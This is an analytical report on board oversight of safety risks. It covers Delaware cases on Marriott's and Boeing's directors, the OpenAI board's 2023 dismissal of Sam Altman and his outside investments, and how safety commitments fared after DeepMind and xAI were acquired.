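Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in September 2016. Two years later, it discovered that intruders had been in Starwood's guest reservation database since 2014. Marriott initially estimated that the breach involved up to 500 million guests. Shareholders sued, alleging that the directors hadn't properly checked Starwood's cybersecurity before buying the company and had then kept its weak systems running.

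The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in October 2021. The limitation period had run out on the claims about the checks before the purchase, and the claims about the period after it failed on the merits. Marriott's directors relied mainly on the company's own managers, who regularly reported to the board and its audit committee on cyber risk, and the company had also hired outside consultants. Managers had told the directors about weaknesses in Starwood's security and how they planned to deal with them. Nobody had told the board about the intruders until Marriott found them.

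Zurn (2026) drew two points from this ruling in another Delaware case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Updates about parts of Starwood's security that needed improvement were not red flags, and a board that tries to fix a problem and fails has generally not acted in bad faith. She also cited the SolarWinds ruling for the principle that, where no statute applies, directors may decide how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders.

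If an intruder stole an AI developer's model weights through a start-up the developer had just bought, shareholders would probably have a claim much like the one against Marriott's directors. The claim would be likely to fail if managers had told the board that the start-up's network was weak and that repairs were under way, even if the repairs were too slow. The company itself could still have to pay. Britain's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020 for failing to keep guests' data secure, a year before the Delaware court found no adequate claim against its directors.

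### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. In both cases a faulty sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down, and the pilots lacked adequate training to override it. Boeing engineers had raised concerns before the crashes, according to Aneiros and Woody in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*.

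Little of this reached the directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026) recounts that the board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings until after the second crash. Directors depended on managers to raise the subject. After the first crash, they accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe without having anyone else check.

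In September 2021 Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the main claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) identifies two board failures in her ruling: the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, and it ignored red flags between the crashes. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of recent Delaware cases that went against directors at this early stage.

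The directors disputed this account in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, pointing out that Zurn had ruled on a partial record and saying they expected the full one to help them. The full record never came before the court, because the parties settled that November. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million, which the directors' liability insurers paid, according to Exame. Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The court had dismissed the claim against the company's officers, who had given the directors too little information, so the ruling that preceded the settlement went only against the directors.

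### The door plug and the company that built the fuselage

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The fuselage came from Spirit AeroSystems, an independent supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX, and had arrived at Boeing's factory with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place. After replacing the rivets, they closed the plug without putting the bolts back, inspecting the plug or recording what they had removed.

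By this time Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Under the reporting system, directors were meant to learn of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. Managers regularly told the board about defects in Spirit's work and the plans to reduce them, including about a dozen repair stations at Boeing's sites. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its finances and operations.

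Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit. Their complaint contained 95 pages of allegations about what managers had told the board over three years, and treated nearly all of it as red flags. Zurn refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and quoted the defendants' line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A red flag has to show so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm that ignoring it would imply directors knowingly disregarded their duty. It also has to concern something similar to what later went wrong. Many of the reports, such as those about lost tools and retaliation against inspectors, were not shown to be connected with the missing bolts.

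The opinion treats the supplier only as a source of risk to Boeing's own business. Zurn classed the reports of Spirit's defects, and the repairs they required, with ordinary business risks, which courts leave to directors. She did not set out a separate duty to oversee a supplier. The matter arguably had a legal side, because in May 2021 Boeing had settled three cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, over its supervision of suppliers and had promised closer oversight of certain parts. Zurn mentions the settlement in her account of the facts but doesn't rely on it in her analysis of the red flags. Even if she had, the shareholders would have needed to connect Spirit's bad rivets to the bolts that Boeing's staff left out.

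The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. They compared the case to *Massey Energy* (2011), in which a chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money while the board went along with him. Zurn found no such defiance at Boeing. Managers had rated the risks to the production schedule, and Boeing had delayed production increases when defects or regulators required it. If an AI developer's board approved an ambitious launch date, it would probably get the same protection, particularly if it had postponed launches before.

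Two other parts of the ruling are less reassuring. Workers at Boeing had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and managers told directors in 2023 that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn found no red flag that required the board to act, because managers were still working on it. Directors also knew that the FAA had sent Boeing notices about compliance. The shareholders said some of these were about missing records of removed parts, part of what went wrong with the door plug. But the complaint didn't show that directors knew what the notices were about, and this counted in their favour. Neither conclusion is wrong when the question is whether directors acted in bad faith, but a careful director would have asked what the notices were about.

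Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* notes that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which prevents the shareholders from filing the same claims again. But by November 2026, three state pension funds had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suit, according to *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court* (Corso, 2026). Boeing had agreed in June 2024 to buy Spirit, partly to improve the safety and quality of its planes, after already trying quality plans and an investment.

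### Why some claims survived

Exame attributes the different results for Boeing to what the board did, and recorded, before each accident. This fits the other Delaware cases fairly well. The claims against the directors of Puda Coal, and of Boeing in 2021, survived because the boards seemed to have no working way to learn about a central danger. The claims at Kandi and AmerisourceBergen survived because the directors had received specific evidence of wrongdoing or unreliable reporting, and the record suggested that they had not responded adequately. The claims against Marriott's directors, and against Boeing's after the reforms, failed because the directors had heard about problems together with managers' plans for solving them. The size of the harm doesn't explain these results, since nobody was hurt at Kandi, while the Marriott breach involved hundreds of millions of guests.

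In the two claims that failed, the directors still got most of their information from management. The courts didn't require a second source that could show whether managers' reports were accurate or complete. A board can therefore satisfy the duty of oversight while depending heavily on the executives it oversees, at least until something gives it reason to doubt them.

A case about the insurer MetLife, also from 2020, shows how much a board can miss without being liable. After a settlement with regulators in 2012, MetLife improved the way it traced customers in its life insurance business, but not in its pension business. Its chief auditor later told the audit committee about weak controls there, and the committee allegedly didn't follow up. The company eventually took a $510 million charge. McLaughlin and McGovern report that the Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim because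 failing to connect the two problems might be unwise but didn't show bad faith. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors could probably escape liability if they made one testing contractor close a security hole and never asked whether the others had the same one.

Aneiros and Woody describe the legal minimum that stood for nearly two decades as "not nothing". They see a modest shift in shareholders' favour since 2019, but the suits that survived involved fairly egregious facts. Since the 2026 ruling, lawyers have advised boards to do somewhat more than the minimum. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards clearly assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain effective ways to escalate and fix problems, and keep records made at the time that show directors engaging with the risks. Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026)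 adds that good records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

This is sensible advice for avoiding liability, and some of it also improves safety. But minutes can prove only that directors discussed what they were told. To find out whether it was true, someone has to check the work. Members of Boeing's safety committee joined an inspection of the factory on January 18, 2024, thirteen days after the door plug came off. Delaware law had not required them to visit before the accident, when they might have seen how workers were recording the parts they removed.

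## What happened when OpenAI's board depended on its chief executive?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and the board reversed its decision within days. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him later left OpenAI, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

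In the Delaware cases, shareholders complained about what directors had failed to learn, but at OpenAI the complaints came from the directors themselves. They say they learned important facts late or by chance because they depended on Altman for information. Several of their complaints concerned outside organisations: Microsoft, start-ups in which Altman held shares, and an investment fund that carried OpenAI's name. Altman and OpenAI dispute much of this.

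Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a rival AI business, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. They included parts of the depositions of Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the former directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. They testified under oath, but most had been on one side or the other of the 2023 dispute. Journalists have also published detailed accounts based on interviews with insiders. Some of those insiders probably also testified, so a press report that agrees with the testimony doesn't always confirm it independently.

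In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). An executive might in good faith have thought ChatGPT too minor for the board, since OpenAI had offered developers the underlying model for months and its staff reportedly regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. The complaints about the fund and the Microsoft partnership are more serious because they are harder to explain that way.

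### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in 2021 and marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, which normally invests a company's own money under the company's control. But according to Hu's *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, the fund was investing $175 million from OpenAI's partners, such as Microsoft, and OpenAI was not an investor. Altman raised the money, made the investment decisions and legally owned the fund.

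A venture fund usually has a general partner, who controls it and normally takes a share of the profits, and limited partners, who supply most of the money and have little say. Altman held the general partner's position, so a director who discovered this would have had good reason to ask whether he was making money from it.

In summer 2023, an OpenAI director overheard a mention of the fund at a dinner party and learned that it was allegedly not paying out to the investors who were supposed to benefit. This account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman, and is summarized in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). The board asked questions for months, and met with what Futurism's *Trial by Fire* calls obfuscation, before it learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner said in her 2024 interview that Altman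 had never told the board that he owned it, while constantly describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI replied that Altman had no financial interest in the fund despite owning it, and that the structure was temporary. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Altman testified in May 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that it would have caused problems for anyone else to hold it.

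These accounts don't really contradict each other. Toner complained that the directors didn't know who controlled the fund, and OpenAI answered that Altman, who controlled it, wasn't profiting from it. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge it. Control was also valuable in itself, since Altman decided which start-ups received money from a fund with OpenAI's name on it. The structure was described as temporary, but it lasted nearly three years and ended only after directors had objected.

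OpenAI changed the arrangement in March 2024. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows that control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. He had led investments in companies including Harvey, Cursor and Ambience Healthcare.

Nobody has linked the fund to a safety failure, but one could have gone unexamined. If a start-up the fund had invested in misused an OpenAI model, the chief executive could have decided whether to cut off its access while also controlling the fund. The directors wouldn't have known to ask someone else to decide.

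### Microsoft and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, shared a review panel (not a board of directors) called the Deployment Safety Board. In an account of its safety policies for the British government's AI summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had set up the panel's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or further deployment, for example in a partner's product. The companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

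The safety reviews were fairly rough. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner said in her deposition that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Approval was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe, but it was one of OpenAI's few formal checks, and directors could at least ask whether a model had received it.

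In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. This may have been an honest mistake, but she discovered it only because she didn't rely on a summary. In her 2024 interview, she said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes several times, which made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

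### The test in India

At around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's clearance. The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, and reported that Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine in 2022.

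McCauley heard about it by accident, when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". The meeting had lasted six hours, by Hagey's account, and neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned India. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's commentary on the New Yorker article, quotes the passage describing this, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". At the 2026 trial McCauley testified that she had worried Altman was not open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman.

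The accounts conflict on who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. According to Madhyamam's version of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leaders did not learn of it at the time. In Hagey's and Zvi's versions, Altman is at fault for not telling the directors, which makes sense only if he knew by the time of the meeting. Perhaps Microsoft started the test without telling him and he found out later. If he still hadn't heard by the meeting, he concealed nothing, and people below him had not passed the news up. In either case, an ordinary employee knew about the breach before the directors did.

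A smaller difference is that some accounts say Microsoft tested GPT-4, while the passage Zvi quotes describes an early version of ChatGPT. This may be loose wording, since ChatGPT is a product that runs on such models. It is also unclear how far the safety review had got. The lapse would be less serious if the companies had started a review but not finished it than if nobody had requested one.

The account of the conversation after the meeting probably comes mostly from McCauley or people she told, so its appearance in both a 2025 book and a 2026 magazine article adds little confirmation. The claim that the test lacked clearance is better supported, because Hilton also spoke about it.

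OpenAI's answer on safety has been more general. Hu reported that, after Altman's return, OpenAI said an independent investigation had found no wrongdoing by him over product safety or the company's finances. That finding could be true even if he failed to mention the test, because Microsoft ran it and he may not have thought it important.

Of these episodes, the India test bears most directly on safety, because a partner gave the public an unreleased model before the safety review that both companies had set up. None of the accounts describes anyone being harmed. Zvi argues that the test had lasting effects because the chatbot persona "Sydney" ended up in later training data, but this is his interpretation. The reporting failure is more certain. OpenAI's directors had no regular way to learn that a partner had skipped a safety review, and they found out because one employee happened to speak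 to one director.

### Relying on a different executive

By autumn 2023, the independent directors Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo wanted evidence, so they asked Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, to compile what he had. He described the result in a deposition on October 1, 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which became Exhibit 19 in Musk's lawsuit. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

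Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the joint safety board. The alleged lie concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had never spoken to Kwon about it and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, but he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge and now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

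The directors had stopped depending on Altman partly by relying on Murati. Her screenshots were better evidence than gossip because they showed what people had actually written. But she chose which messages to pass on, and Sutskever didn't check them with the other people involved. Kwon could have said whether Altman had misquoted him, and the joint safety board's records would have shown whether the review took place. But asking Kwon or requesting the records might have alerted Altman to the directors' doubts. An internal audit team that checked such records every few months would have avoided this problem, because nobody would have thought its questions unusual.

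The directors' weak evidence became a problem once they had dismissed the chief executive. Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, or the executive team would quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from the directors either and called the episode "amateur city", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft had a large investment to protect, and Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication. But Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal, also agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive but couldn't make the decision last.

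### Helion, Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. Most of his wealth is outside the company. He acquired shares in hundreds of start-ups, some of which later made lucrative deals with OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation of April 2026 carried by Mint. At the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with three companies he has a stake in: the payments firm Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the nuclear fusion company Helion. Altman answered attacks on his credibility by saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

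Helion is the most important of these. Altman has owned shares in it since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021, his largest single investment until then. A funding round announced in January 2025 valued the company at $5.4 billion. Helion had planned that in 2024 its latest machine would produce more electricity than it used, but the company missed that target and later began to run short of cash.

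Altman then proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a new round that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion. Some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would work and saw no immediate benefit to OpenAI. OpenAI refused to invest, but it signed a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams generate. Helion has mentioned the contract to investors while trying to raise $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Thrive Capital, an investment firm that is also a large investor in OpenAI, was set to lead that round.

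A hypothetical example shows how much such a deal can be worth to an executive. Suppose an executive owns 10% of Helion (not Altman's actual stake) and no shares in OpenAI. The figures ignore the small drop in that percentage when Helion issues new shares.

| Valuation of Helion | Value of a hypothetical 10% stake | Gain since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion, January 2025 | $540 million | none |
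| $15 billion, the smaller round | $1.5 billion | $960 million |
| $35 billion, Altman's proposal | $3.5 billion | $2.96 billion |

At the highest valuation, the executive's paper gain is almost six times what OpenAI would have invested. If Helion failed, OpenAI would lose its $500 million, and the executive would bear none of that loss. The executive could be sincere about fusion and still find it hard to judge whether OpenAI should pay that price. The contract to buy power isn't necessarily the reason for the $15 billion valuation, since investors may have had other grounds for optimism.

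In summer 2025, Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about building data centres in space, and proposed that OpenAI acquire it or become its controlling shareholder. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, which is now the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI said in December that the talks were no longer active, but discussions about a launch agreement continued in 2026. A conflict-of-interest policy that covered only shares in the executive's own name could have missed the Hydrazine investment.

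Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces, and is a director, but a spokesperson said he owns no equity in it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in Merge Labs and would work with it on AI. Altman therefore owes duties to both companies, even though he doesn't stand to profit as a shareholder in either. Of the three companies, Merge Labs has the most obvious possible connection to model safety. If it wanted early access to an OpenAI model, someone other than Altman should decide.

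### What recusal leaves open

OpenAI's main answer to questions about Helion is that Altman recused himself from OpenAI's decisions about the start-up. The recusal is useful, and OpenAI's refusal to invest suggests that others could reject a deal he wanted. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was difficult to serve on both boards while the companies explored working together.

But Altman could stay out of the decision and still propose the deal. Employees had to assess an investment they knew their chief executive wanted. Some avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it, fearing their messages might end up in court. A chief executive who stays out of one decision still influences his colleagues' pay and careers, which may discourage them from criticising his idea. If staff stop writing down their doubts, the people making the decision may never hear them.

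Recusal from one decision may also fail to cover related agreements. OpenAI turned down the investment but signed the power contract, which could raise the value of Altman's shares too. A board that considered each deal separately might approve a contract without noticing that it helped a company the board had declined to invest in.

Some agreements don't involve the developer. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion, and it did. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. This doesn't prove that anyone traded one investment for the other. OpenAI had no decision to make about the Helion investment, so recusal at OpenAI couldn't have addressed the possible conflict.

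Whoever takes over a decision from a conflicted executive needs to be independent too. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) pointed out that Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman stepped aside and Brockman decided instead, much of the conflict might remain.

The cases involving power contracts and rockets show how a conflict of interest can continue after a company has identified it. They are little evidence of whether OpenAI's models are safe, but a conflict could continue in the same way if an executive owned shares in a testing contractor.

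### The review and the unpublished policy

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board oversaw an outside review of the events that led to his dismissal. When the review ended in early 2024, OpenAI published its conclusion that he had done nothing wrong over product safety or finances, but did not publish a full report. According to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. The investigators briefed directors orally. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received these briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

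Zvi calls the review "mostly fake" and says it concentrated on possible crimes. He has criticised Altman for years, and without a report outsiders cannot tell whether he is right about the review's scope. Even a thorough review could have cleared Altman of financial wrongdoing without deciding whether the directors had received accurate information.

The new board also said it had created an audit committee to examine possible conflicts of interest involving directors and executives, including Altman. It strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy but, Mint reported, never disclosed the details. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) reports that the committee's findings have never been published. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy lets an executive propose a deal with his own company,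 or whether it covers a husband's investments. OpenAI made further commitments on safety oversight in a 2025 agreement with California, but publishing this policy would show something more basic, which is how the company handles conflicts.

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, defended Altman at the trial, testifying that he had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Taylor's evidence deserves some weight because he has seen Altman's disclosures and most critics haven't. But he joined the board after the 2023 dismissal, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what earlier directors had been told. Altman may well have disclosed more after the board had dismissed him and adopted a stricter policy.

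### Congress, the states and the end of Musk's lawsuit

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. He said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held shares. He asked for a briefing from the OpenAI lawyer or other officer who oversees the audit committee, and for all documents about that committee and OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. The deadline was May 22. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that the House committee had demanded testimony from Altman, but in the letter Comer asked only for the briefing and the documents.

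The Republican attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana accused Altman of a history of self-dealing in a letter to the SEC. They asked the regulator to examine his conflicts of interest before OpenAI sold shares to the public. They argued that his finances have only "limited alignment" with OpenAI's because he has no direct equity in the company. That concern is reasonable, but neither letter contains much new evidence, since both rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The timing was also convenient for Musk, whose lawsuit was then at trial and whose government cost-cutting project Comer had supported.

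That lawsuit ended on May 18, 2026, without a ruling on most of what the witnesses had described. Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. A nine-member jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

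Musk's claims were late, so the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable purpose. It also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict doesn't establish whether Altman was candid with his board. The claims were about the nonprofit's purpose and money, so even a ruling in Musk's favour might not have settled who knew about the test in India.

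Shareholders may eventually learn more about Altman's investments. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed a prospectus for a stock market listing. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies connected to its executives. But the public can't read a confidential filing, and Altman has said OpenAI will not list in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

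## What happens to safety oversight when an AI company is bought?

When one company buys another, the buyer's board gets the final say over what the acquired company does. Directors whom the buyer appoints can then rewrite the acquired company's internal policies. For example, a start-up may have promised not to release any model until an outside tester approves it. After the sale, the start-up must still obey the law, but the new directors can drop the promise if it is only a company policy.

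Sellers who want a safety promise to outlast the sale have to make it in a form the buyer can't cancel alone. They can put it in a contract with someone outside the corporate group, such as a hospital, who can sue if the company breaks it. They can also write it into the acquired company's charter and give an outsider a special share that lets them block changes to the charter. Or they can leave a power with a separate body. For example, the OpenAI Foundation would keep its right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors even if someone bought all the Group's other shares.

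A contract between the buyer and the company it buys is much weaker. Once the sale closes, the buyer controls both parties, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue the parent that appoints its directors. The sellers could enforce the contract if it gave them that right, but by then they have been paid and may work for the buyer.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, according to 9to5Google's summary of the article. If DeepMind created artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, an ethics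 board was to have sole control of it.

If this account is accurate, the ethics board had more power than most such boards, which can only advise. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so someone would have had to declare that DeepMind had built it before the board could take control. A less capable model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers might never have come under the board's control.

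Outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepMind's ethics board did anything. According to The Guardian, the public learned of it only through a leak to a news site. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed it existed and presented it as a sign of the company's leadership on ethics, but DeepMind consistently refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. Secrecy may have helped members speak freely, but it also meant an outsider with a warning wouldn't have known whom to contact.

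DeepMind's founders later sought more legal independence from Google. They considered a structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks with Google were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Such executives can probably stop a project more easily than outsiders could, but they work for the buyer and are poorly placed to resist it. The founders had also lost most of their bargaining power by selling the company, since Google had already bought the control they were asking it to give up.

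In April 2023 Google brought DeepMind further into the company by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). He may have as much influence over safety as he had before, but anyone who trusted DeepMind's promises because he ran it now has to trust his successor too.

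### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind's health business had a different and much more public kind of oversight. DeepMind Health, launched in February 2016, made Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with sudden kidney damage. At the launch, the company announced a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, which eventually had nine members.

Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had broad access to the company's work and signed no non-disclosure agreements, according to the panel's second annual report (2018). They could hire experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense, and the company's only condition was that they publish a report every year. DeepMind budgeted £50,000 for the panel's first year, and the panel spent another £9,315, according to Quartz. The panel commissioned a legal opinion and a security audit. In comments published by the Science Media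 Centre, the head of the Royal Statistical Society praised these arrangements and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy them.

In 2017 the review panel criticised an unclear data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, the London hospital group that first used Streams, as well as minor security weaknesses and too little work with the public. DeepMind dealt with the security weaknesses and greatly improved its public engagement. However, a day before the panel's first report came out, Britain's data protection regulator had ruled that the Royal Free broke the law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test the app.

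In June 2018 DeepMind Health's panel of independent reviewers asked how the company could protect itself if its owner, Alphabet, ordered it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The panel recommended finding ways to make voluntary commitments reliable even after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied for the company that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and the panel, itself a voluntary commitment with no legal right to continue, came to an end.

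DeepMind's review panel could investigate and publish its findings, but its main sanction was to embarrass the company. Under rules agreed in 2018, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative nominated new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI made the final decision. Reviewers also had to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The notice period is reasonable because it lets the company correct errors, but letting the company have the final say on reviewers is harder to defend.

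The hospitals had better protection than the public. Every contract the panel reviewed restricted how DeepMind could use patients' data, and the hospitals could enforce those contracts without DeepMind's permission.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025. Musk controlled all three companies, so xAI, unlike DeepMind, didn't get a new controlling owner. But final responsibility for Grok's safety moved to a board that also oversees rockets and satellite internet.

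SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026), which took effect on June 11, assigns oversight of AI risk to the audit committee. The committee must have at least three independent directors, although Nasdaq allows newly listed companies some time to comply. It meets at least quarterly, can hire outside experts at the company's expense, and periodically meets the head of internal audit separately from other managers. These separate meetings give directors a source of information besides the executives who run the AI business.

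The charter lists AI as one risk for the committee to oversee, alongside data privacy and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention model tests, safety incidents or a power to stop a release. Members must be able to read financial statements but need no knowledge of AI. The committee has to provide a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting, auditing and securities law. An engineer worried about a model could report a breach of the law or the company's code of conduct, but the charter doesn't guarantee anonymity for such a report.

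The committee would also find it hard to overrule Musk, who is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), estimated that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to elect the whole board. Independent directors can question him and put their objections on record, but they depend on his votes to keep their seats. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) argued in a letter to SpaceX that investors' votes should be proportional to their holdings, because this would keep the board accountable to all shareholders. Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* (2026) argues that the stronger a founder's control, the more a board needs to show independence in practice. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware rulings on oversight don't govern its directors, though they might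 still persuade a Texas court.

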